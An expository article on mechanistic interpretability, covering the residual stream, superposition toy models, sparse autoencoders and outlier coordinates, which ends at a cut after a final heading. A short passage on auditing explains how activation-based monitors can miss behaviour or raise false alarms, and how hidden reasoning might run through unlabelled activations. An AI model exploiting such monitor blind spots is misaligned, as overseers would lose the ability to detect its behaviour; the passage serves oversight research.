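# Whether interpretable features align with neurons or with subspaces of the residual stream, and why some subspaces resist interpretation

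## Neurons, directions and subspaces in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Today it mainly studies language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a long list of numbers, and transform those lists layer by layer to produce a score for every possible next token. Anyone with a model's weights can print out all of these numbers, but they are unlabeled and far too numerous to take in at once, so an analyst has to break the activity into smaller units and study those separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) starts from this need. Researchers still disagree about whether the units should be single neurons (which the architecture already defines), directions that mix many neurons, or whole subspaces of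 several directions.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the list of numbers at a position. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i, in slightly different notation, as

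rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ, with r₀ = e.

Here e is the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for the token at the start, aᵢ is the output of the attention part, and mᵢ is the output of the MLP. All of these vectors have the same length, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case. The equation doesn't show that the MLP takes its input after attention has added its output to the stream. An analyst can therefore measure the stream at two points in each layer, which Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, label "mid" and "post". The equation also leaves out normalization, which rescales the vector before each part takes it in.

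Because every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the embedding plus all earlier outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds remains for later layers unless one of them subtracts it. The heads in an attention layer run in parallel, and each works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can use parts of the stream that do not interfere with each other.

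An MLP typically has four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many units have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expected activations of this kind to be unusually hard to interpret.

### Three things that papers call neurons

An MLP works in two steps. Leaving out constant terms, they are

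h = σ(W₁x), then m = W₂h.

The vector x is the residual stream at the "mid" point, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. The simplest example is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry of h belongs to one hidden unit. A hidden unit has a vector of input weights, which determines what activates it, and a vector of output weights, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as this pair of vectors.

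Many newer models use a gated version, h = SiLU(Gx) ⊙ (W₁x), where G is another weight matrix, SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each neuron is still one entry of h, but its activation can be strongly negative as well as positive.

The literature applies the word "neuron" to other quantities too, or compares them with neurons as though they were the same kind of thing:

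| Quantity | Entries in GPT-2 Small | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden activations, h | 3,072 | After the nonlinearity, before the projection back to the stream |
| MLP output, m | 768 | After that projection, before the addition |
| Residual stream, r | 768 | The running total |

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, say in a footnote that they use "neuron" for any coordinate axis of the model's activations, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* likewise refers to the "neuron basis" of the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word only for axes that something in the architecture makes special, and they call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

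The axes of the hidden activations matter because the nonlinearity σ acts on each activation separately, so a different choice of axes would give a different function. No such nonlinearity acts on MLP outputs or residual coordinates, so in theory their axes are arbitrary, though trained models depart from this somewhat. From here on, "neuron" means a hidden unit of an MLP, and "residual coordinate" means an entry of the residual stream.

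Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used MLP outputs as the "neurons", so a finding that neurons explain little may be about those outputs rather than the neurons themselves.

### Directions, subspaces and rotations

A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, and most of the vocabulary in this field comes from the geometry of that space. A direction is a vector of length 1. The amount of a direction in an activation is their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A coordinate axis is a direction with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

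A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of some directions. For example, two non-parallel arrows from the origin define a plane. The subspace's orthogonal complement contains every vector at right angles to it, and each activation splits in exactly one way into a part in the subspace and a part in the complement. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a 32-dimensional subspace has a 736-dimensional complement.

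A rotation turns the whole space without changing lengths or angles. Its matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that changes nothing. Such matrices can also reflect the space, but that makes no difference here. Huang and Hahn obtain subspaces by rotating the activations and then splitting the new coordinates into groups, one per subspace.

A two-dimensional example shows why rotating the basis can be useful. Suppose a model stores two features in a plane: "the text is French", with strength a, and "this token is inside quotation marks", with strength b. The French feature lies along the diagonal u = (1, 1)/√2, and the quotation feature lies along the other diagonal, v = (−1, 1)/√2. The activation is h = au + bv, and its coordinates are (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2.

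| Input | a | b | Original coordinates | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, no quotation marks | 3 | 0 | 2.12, 2.12 | 3, 0 |
| Quotation in another language | 0 | 2 | −1.41, 1.41 | 0, 2 |
| Quotation in French | 3 | 2 | 0.71, 3.54 | 3, 2 |

Each of the original coordinates responds to both features, so someone who inspects them one at a time will call both polysemantic. Turning the plane clockwise by 45 degrees replaces h₁ and h₂ with (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₂ − h₁)/√2, which are exactly a and b, so the features were already separate, but along different axes from those of the stored coordinates.

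The rotation does not have to change the model's behavior either. If a later layer computes the dot product of h with weights w, rotating both gives the same answer, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) replaced a transformer's normalization with a version that does not depend on the choice of axes, then rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and the loss barely changed.

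In a real model, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. A common first attempt at finding it is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the activations have the greatest variance, meaning the average squared distance from their mean. It then finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on.

Suppose features a and b are uncorrelated and lie along the diagonals of a plane. If a has variance 9 and b has variance 1, each original coordinate has variance 5, and PCA recovers the diagonals. If both features have variance 4, every direction in the plane has variance 4, and PCA may return any pair of perpendicular axes. Principal components are therefore the directions in which activity varies most, and they need not be features.

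If a third feature lay in the same plane, no rotation could give each of the three its own axis. Researchers call this kind of overlap between features superposition.

### Features and the linear representation hypothesis

"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is roughly a property of the input for which a sufficiently large network would have a dedicated neuron. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) use the word for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure in a model's activations or change by editing them. For practical purposes, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents and that an analyst hopes to name.

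The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent features as directions. In the notation of the example, an activation is a sum of terms like au, one for each feature present, where a is the feature's strength and u is its fixed direction. The features can be very complicated functions of the text, because only the last step, from the strengths to the activation vector, has to be linear.

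Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong claim, that all features have directions, from a weak claim, that some do. The strong claim has known counterexamples, such as language models that place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction captures it. The weak claim is hard to refute because one counterexample only shows that one feature is not linear.

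A result also depends on how the analyst defines the feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that use one weighted sum of the activations) distinguished black stones from white ones with 62–75% accuracy. Probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99% at one middle layer. An analyst who tested only for color would have concluded that the model does not represent the board linearly.

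Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that the hypothesis is several different claims. A vector added to activations to change the model's behavior and a vector of probe weights used to detect a property are both lists of d numbers, but they are different mathematical objects. If a matrix A stretches or skews the space, the added vector v becomes Av, while the probe w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. The two rules are the same for rotations, which is why the difference is easy to miss. Yao and colleagues also treat a line and a k-dimensional subspace as different kinds of object. On their account, the circle of weekdays is compatible with linearity if the claim is about a plane.

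### Sparse autoencoders

When there are more features than dimensions, the analyst needs more directions than any rotation can supply. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such an enlarged set from examples. It is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations they have recorded from a model whose weights they leave alone. For an activation x it first computes the strength of each entry in its dictionary,

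fⱼ(x) = ReLU(wⱼ·(x − c) + bⱼ),

and then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x = Σⱼ fⱼ(x)vⱼ + b + ε(x).

Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a detecting vector wⱼ and an output direction vⱼ, while c, bⱼ and b are learned constants. The sum together with b is the reconstruction x̂. Whatever the reconstruction misses is the error term ε(x), so the second equation holds exactly, by definition, however bad the SAE is. Training in the standard version minimizes

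‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x),

where the first part penalizes error and the second part, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses, penalizes activity. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token, which is the "sparse" in the name. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and usually a worse reconstruction.

According to Zhang and colleagues, dictionaries are usually 16 to 128 times as wide as the residual stream. Marks and colleagues used a multiple of 64 for Pythia-70M, a small research model, which gave 32,768 latents. The error terms accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and Marks and colleagues kept them in their analysis as separate components.

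A latent is a candidate feature, but training does not guarantee that it is one, because the objective rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction and has no term for meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also notes that more than one dictionary can account for the same activations.

### Interventions, and what an auditor needs to know

A label based on the inputs that activate a unit shows at most a correlation, so researchers also change activations and observe how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on one input but replace a chosen activation with its value from another input. In ablation, they replace the activation with a fixed value, usually zero or its average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running "The Colosseum is in" with activations from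 "The Louvre is in" and comparing the scores for "Rome" and "Paris". If patching one component moves the answer toward "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark.

With these tools an analyst can ask whether neurons, learned directions or larger subspaces carry a model's features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a trade-off between neurons, which are built into the model but may be polysemantic, and learned features, which may be more meaningful but depend on the procedure that produced them.

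The choice matters to anyone who audits a model. Suppose a monitor's author labels the first coordinate in the table above "French" and sets an alarm for values above 1. The monitor catches plain French text at 2.12 but misses a French quotation at 0.71. A monitor on the second coordinate catches both, but also raises a false alarm on every quotation in another language. A monitor meant to detect users asking for malware could miss requests or raise false alarms in the same way.

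Arora and colleagues hope that tracing a model's internal computation will reveal reasoning steps missing from the model's written output, which an auditor would want to see. But those steps may run through a part of the activations that nobody can label. That part might hold routine information, such as a token's position in the text, or the behavior under investigation. An auditor can't tell which by finding nothing suspicious in the labeled units, or by measuring the unlabeled part's share of the variance, since a component with little variance can still determine which token comes next.

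## Why features need not line up with neurons

The superposition argument is the main theoretical reason to doubt that neurons are the right units. It holds that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, in which case many features cannot have their own axis. Elhage and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 using very small networks.

### The superposition argument

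The argument starts from a shortage of dimensions. GPT-2 Small has 768 residual coordinates and 3,072 neurons in each layer, but text refers to far more people, places and idioms than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models can produce facts about little-known people, including several of the researchers, who presumably come up in fewer than one token in a million. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, note that once features outnumber neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each. The shortage depends on how many features the model represents, so a model that represented only a few hundred would have enough neurons for them even if the world had ten million properties.

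Most features are also sparse, meaning that their strength is zero on most inputs. Few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example. Two unrelated sparse features seldom occur together, so an overlap between their directions seldom does harm.

High-dimensional spaces have plenty of room for slight overlaps. A d-dimensional space holds only d directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. The overlap between two directions is their dot product. For n directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

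√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))),

a classical bound that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use in their theory. With 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension, this minimum is only 0.036, which corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees.

A dot product with one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, even slightly. Researchers call this interference. The last premise is that a nonlinearity can filter it out. With a negative constant added to its input, a ReLU outputs zero for every small reading but still gives a positive output for a strong feature.

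The smallest example has two features on one line, with activation h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers x₁ if x₂ is zero, and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂ if x₁ is zero. If both features have strength 1, h is zero and both are lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to compare decoders, which are rules for recovering features from an activation. As the features become rarer, the share of variance that the ReLU decoder misses shrinks toward zero, but every linear decoder still misses at least half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

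The filter works only if few features are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat each feature as on or off and ask when a ReLU decoder identifies exactly which features are on. If the feature directions are well spread, then, ignoring constant factors, the decoder almost always succeeds on random combinations of up to d/log n active features, but it is guaranteed to succeed on every combination only up to about √d.

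A model can store fewer features than the exponential number of available directions suggests. If every feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, adding features also raises the number that are active together. Elhage and colleagues use a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to conclude that the number of recoverable features then grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The ratio of features to dimensions is higher when features are active less often.

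### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested the argument with a model that has only two steps:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x is a list of feature strengths, which the experimenter knows because the setting is artificial. Each strength is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The matrix W compresses x into a shorter activation h, and its column wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The second step computes x′, an estimate of x, from h. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

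With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the number of features the model stored depended on their sparsity. When all features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the model never stored more features than it had dimensions.

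The loss shows why the ReLU makes this difference. For inputs with a single active feature at strength 1, it is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first sum gets smaller as the model represents more features. The second is the loss from interference. The ReLU removes part of this loss, because an overlap adds nothing if it is negative or if a negative bias bⱼ cancels it. In the linear model the corresponding term is Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)², so every overlap adds to the loss, whatever its sign.

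The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Number the features 1 to 5 around the circle, 72 degrees apart, and give all five vectors the same squared length L² and the same bias b. The dot product of neighbors is L² cos 72° = 0.309L², and for features that are not neighbors it is L² cos 144° = −0.809L². To recover one active feature of strength 1 exactly, its own output has to be 1 and its neighbors' outputs have to be 0:

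L² + b = 1 and 0.309L² + b = 0.

Subtracting gives L² = 1/0.691 = 1.447, so b = −0.447. The two remaining features receive negative inputs, which the ReLU sets to zero. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained also have vectors longer than 1, which make up for a slightly negative bias. The exact values depend on the mix of strengths in the training data.

| Active features | x′₁ | x′₂ | x′₃ | x′₄ | x′₅ |
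|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at strength 0.5 | 0.276 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 at strength 1 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 at strength 1 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias that removes interference also shrinks weak features, and any feature below strength 0.309 disappears. When two neighboring features are active together, both are recovered, but too strongly. In the bottom row, features 1 and 3 each lower the other's reading by 1.171, so both vanish. Each also adds 0.447 to the reading of feature 2, which then appears although it is absent. A better decoder wouldn't help, because feature 2 alone at strength 0.618 would produce exactly the same activation.

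Such collisions are inevitable when enough features share a plane, unless there are restrictions on which features can occur together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by storing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Dark red (red 1/3, green 0, blue 0) and salmon (red 1, green 2/3, blue 2/3) are stored as the same point. If no color can contain more than two of the three components, each point represents only one color, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

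The pentagon works mostly because its features are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon with each feature active on 5% of inputs. If the five features are independent, two or more are then active together on only 2.3% of inputs. If each were active on 50% of inputs, that figure would rise to 81%, and the pentagon would be useless.

### From directions to subspaces

Some features never occur together, however common each one is. For example, the previous token cannot be both "the" and "a", and the subject of a sentence cannot be Alice if it is Bob. Huang and Hahn argue that this mutual exclusiveness may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. Mutually exclusive features can share dimensions with little loss, whereas features that often occur together are better represented in orthogonal directions.

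*Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives an example with two such groups. The features "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" lie along a separate axis. With vectors of length 1, any two of the throws have a dot product of −0.5, and heads and tails have a dot product of −1. Since all interference within a group is negative, ReLU removes it without a bias term, and the groups do not interfere with each other. Five features therefore fit in three dimensions, and the model recovers every combination of a throw and a coin toss exactly, at any strength. The pentagon uses one dimension fewer, but it loses both features in half of all pairs and exaggerates them in the other half.

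Huang and Hahn trained a larger version of the toy model, with 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20. On each input, each group had a 25% chance of having no active features, and otherwise had one active feature, chosen at random. After training, the model left 5.9% of the variance in the features unexplained. Features from different groups were always perpendicular. The 20 features in each group had overlapping directions within a five-dimensional subspace.

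Sparsity alone could not have produced this division, because all 40 features are equally sparse. Each is active on 3.75% of inputs, and any two features from different groups are active together on only about 0.14%. But whenever a feature is active, the other 19 features in its own group are always off, while there is a 75% chance that some feature in the other group is active. Overlap with the other group would therefore cause interference most of the time.

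The separation weakens if the groups are rarely active together. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, so that both were active on only about 6% of inputs, they overlapped slightly. The separation also breaks down when the model has too few dimensions. With four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, the model left 6.6% of the variance unexplained in 12 dimensions but 16.6% in 10. In 10 dimensions it superposed the two larger groups, whose individual features are active less often.

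An exclusive group works like a variable in a program, which takes one value at a time. In the ideal case that Huang and Hahn describe, the variable has a subspace and its values are directions within that subspace. A list of the directions alone would have 40 items and wouldn't show which ones are alternatives to each other. Finding the two subspaces first identifies the two variables, and a researcher can then look for the values each one takes.

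Looking for subspaces also has a practical advantage. A rotation can separate the two groups because their subspaces are perpendicular, but no rotation can give 40 features separate axes in 12 dimensions. Neighbor distance minimization (NDM), Huang and Hahn's method for finding subspaces, recovered both groups in this toy model from the activations alone.

Some real features are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied superposition with features that record which words a piece of internet text contains. Many words tend to occur together, and the model learned directions for them that made active features reinforce each other, while ReLU still prevented false positives. Such reinforcement also arises between neighbors in the pentagon, where each raises the other's reading by 0.447. Elhage and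 colleagues had already seen something similar in their experiments, where features that occurred together became perpendicular if there was room and moved close together if there was not.

This makes it harder to infer variables from groups of features. Features may share a subspace because they exclude each other or because they occur together, and an analyst who has found a subspace still has to determine which.

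### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity, and the two are easy to confuse. Shi and colleagues keep them apart by defining superposition without mentioning neurons. On their definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified type can recover each of them to within a stated tolerance. Neurons can be polysemantic even when features do not meet this definition, for at least three reasons.

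**Rotated features.** In the earlier example of French text and quotation marks, both coordinates were polysemantic, but the two features were perpendicular, so there was no superposition. The same can happen across a whole layer. Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron can help represent every input even if there are no more features than dimensions.

A network may have a good reason to rotate features in this way. Suppose it has to multiply two quantities, x and y. Since

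xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

some neurons can respond to x + y and others to x − y, and together they can approximate the two squares with straight pieces. An analyst who varies x and y separately would find that every neuron responds to both and might call them all polysemantic. Yet there are only two quantities in two dimensions, and x + y and x − y are just the original axes turned by 45 degrees and rescaled.

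**Nonlinear codes.** A model could also pack two features into one number. Elhage and colleagues give the formula

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

where x and y lie between 0 and 1, Z is a whole number, and the brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.73 and y = 0.42, t is 0.742. The first decimal place stores x to one digit and the later ones store y. A neuron with activation t carries both features, but no weighted sum can extract y from it. When Elhage and colleagues replaced the sudden jumps in this formula with steep slopes, which a network can compute, it still preserved dense random values better than linear compression did. They nevertheless think that models are unlikely to use such codes widely.

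**Compositional codes.** Four on–off neurons can distinguish 16 objects, such as all combinations of four shapes and four colors, if each object has its own pattern of activity. When the patterns are assigned arbitrarily, each neuron is active for eight objects that may have nothing in common, and only the whole pattern identifies the object. Whether this counts as superposition depends on the definition of a feature. If each object is a feature, there are more features than neurons, so Elhage and colleagues classify the code as superposition. If features must be reusable properties such as "red" or "triangle", the code contains none, even though it has more patterns than neurons.

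An analyst who finds polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't yet know whether a rotation will separate the features or an SAE is needed. Neither approach is sure to work on a nonlinear code, because both look for directions.

### What the argument proves about neurons

The superposition argument shows that a network can store features and read them back without lining them up with its axes. In the two-step toy model, the output depends only on the dot products between feature directions, which don't change when all the directions are rotated together. The axes of h therefore play no role, and training does not favor orientations of the pentagon that put a feature on an axis over those that don't.

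None of this rules out alignment in a real model. When there are more features than neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, but some may. A single axis can even represent two features, one with positive values and one with negative, as in the pairs of opposite directions above.

Features did align with neurons when Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the hidden values, which makes the hidden axes a privileged basis, as in a transformer's MLP. Many neurons then each represented a single feature. In another experiment, the network had to compute the absolute value of each feature. With three features and six neurons, it used two neurons per feature, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs.

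With 100 features and 40 neurons, the outcome again depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. When they were very sparse, each neuron represented several, and the network still computed useful approximations of the absolute values. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons represented one feature and others represented several, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons.

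Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, and the other features would activate it less strongly. Anyone who labels neurons by the inputs that activate them most would miss the other features. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have seen the same pattern in language models.

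### A test in language models

These results all come from toy models. The evidence that language models use superposition has been mostly indirect, chiefly the success of SAEs at finding interpretable directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests a more specific prediction. If a model computes with overlapping features, it has to suppress interference while preserving real features. It should therefore respond more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two feature directions.

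They took the residual stream at an early layer, turned the activation toward a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far the residual stream moved near the end of the model. Small turns had little effect. At some angle the effect crossed a threshold, and they recorded that angle for each of two directions alone and for a range of mixtures. They then fitted the equation

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

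Here α₁ and α₂ are the threshold angles for the two directions alone, φ sets the proportions of the mixture, and α is the mixture's threshold angle. The exponent p measures how much the pure directions stand out. After allowing for differences in sensitivity between the two directions, a mixture has no larger a threshold angle than a pure direction if p is 2, and a larger one if p is greater than 2.

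The value p = 2 is also a mathematical threshold. At p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the residual stream has dimensions, so it cannot distinguish the much larger number of features that superposition requires.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took candidate feature directions from three sources. They computed contrastive directions by averaging the difference in activation between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They also used the most active latents of an SAE, and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for small changes with large downstream effects. As controls, they used random directions, principal components, and average differences between randomly paired prompts. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column converts each mean exponent p into the extra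 push that an equal mixture needs when both directions are equally sensitive. This extra push is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) − 1, with the size of a push measured by sin α.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
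| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The candidate features stand out from the controls, though the effect is small. If the model responded to each direction entirely separately, an equal mixture would need a 41% larger push. The random differences are the most informative comparison. They are produced the same way as the contrastive directions, except that the paired prompts have no concept in common. The MELBO result is the weakest because its interval almost reaches 2.

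For contrastive directions, the result held in five other models, and the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across changes to the layer, threshold and response measure. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

Inaccurate directions may partly explain why the effect is small. In a toy network with 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons, the true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values for contrastive directions in language models. However, the toy network differs a lot from a language model, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on its exact numbers.

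The experiment supports the claim that some directions are special more strongly than the claim that the model uses superposition. The contrastive set contained 33 directions, far fewer than the residual stream has dimensions, so the test does not show that features outnumber dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the model may respond weakly to small changes because it has learned to be robust in general, or because it tends to move unusual activations back toward familiar ones, rather than because it corrects interference.

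A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. None of their tests used residual coordinates or MLP neurons as candidate directions, so a model could still be especially sensitive to those directions.

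## Testing whether a model's own axes carry meaning

Labeling neurons or residual coordinates one at a time makes sense only if the model's axes differ from other possible sets of axes for the same space. The architecture guarantees such a privileged basis for MLP neurons but not for the residual stream. However, trained models also have special coordinates in the residual stream.

### What the architecture implies

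The nonlinearity ties an MLP to its axes. Suppose two units receive inputs of 3 and −1. ReLU turns these into 3 and 0. Rotating the plane clockwise by 45 degrees first changes the inputs to 1.41 and −2.83. ReLU then leaves 1.41 and 0, and rotating back gives 1 and 1 instead of 3 and 0. Reordering the units, or scaling a unit's input weights up and its output weights down by the same positive factor, leaves the MLP's function unchanged. Changing the output weights can't compensate for a rotation in the same way. The neurons are therefore real parts of the computation, even those that respond to several features.

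Normalization aside, rotating the residual stream doesn't change a model's output if the weight matrices are rotated to match. If training did not favor particular axes, a feature's direction would be random and no coordinate should stand out. Elhage and colleagues point out that each coordinate would then hold about 1/√d of the feature's size in a stream with d coordinates, or about 3% when d is 1,280.

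### Outlier coordinates and kurtosis

Tim Dettmers found that a few residual coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. In 2023 Elhage and colleagues looked for the same effect in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

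The cutoff of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme ones. For one token's activation x, with d coordinates and mean μ, it is

kurtosis = (1/d) Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)⁴ / [(1/d) Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)²]².

An analyst calculates the kurtosis of each token's activations and averages it over many tokens. The numerator averages the fourth powers of deviations from the mean, so extreme values raise it far more than they raise the denominator, which is the squared variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

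A kurtosis of 3 is the natural reference point because the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent draws from a normal distribution. If every feature had a random direction, an activation would be a weighted sum of such directions, so its coordinates would also be normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for a simple case in which the coordinates are normal noise with standard deviation 1 and one of them has an extra value α. The table below gives the results for 768 coordinates. The last column shows how much of α each coordinate receives if a rotation spreads it evenly.

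| Extra value α | Kurtosis | α per coordinate after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 92 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 661 | 3.6 |
| 768 | 764 | 27.7 |

After the rotation, the kurtosis is 3 in every row. One coordinate out of 768 is thus enough to produce a very high kurtosis, so a high value is not evidence about the other 767. The maximum kurtosis is also roughly equal to the number of coordinates, which makes values from models of different widths hard to compare.

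A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are privileged. A kurtosis of 3 is inconclusive because, as Elhage and colleagues note, features whose own strengths are normally distributed would also give 3. In their model the kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

### Eliminating possible causes

Normalization was an obvious possible cause of the extreme activations. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version that skips the subtraction and uses a single scale for all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more extreme.

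Another hypothesis was that rounding errors were the cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights barely affected its performance, as described earlier, so rounding could matter only during training.

To test that, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, so all its layers shared one set of axes and the residual stream used another. In the other model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared axes.

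Both models learned as well as the original, and in both the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3. In the model with one shared rotation, however, the extreme values reappeared in the axes the layers used. In the model with separate rotations, only slight traces remained, mostly in early layers. The extreme values therefore come mainly from many layers using the same axes, and a model can perform well without them.

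The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimizer that trains most transformers. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight in proportion to m/√v. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (10, 1). Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves at 45 degrees to the axes. If the first axis had pointed along the gradient, the gradient would have been (10.05, 0), and Adam would have moved along it. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in either set of axes. Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because they had reached it by elimination and had not trained a model with a different optimizer.

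### Rotating the optimizer

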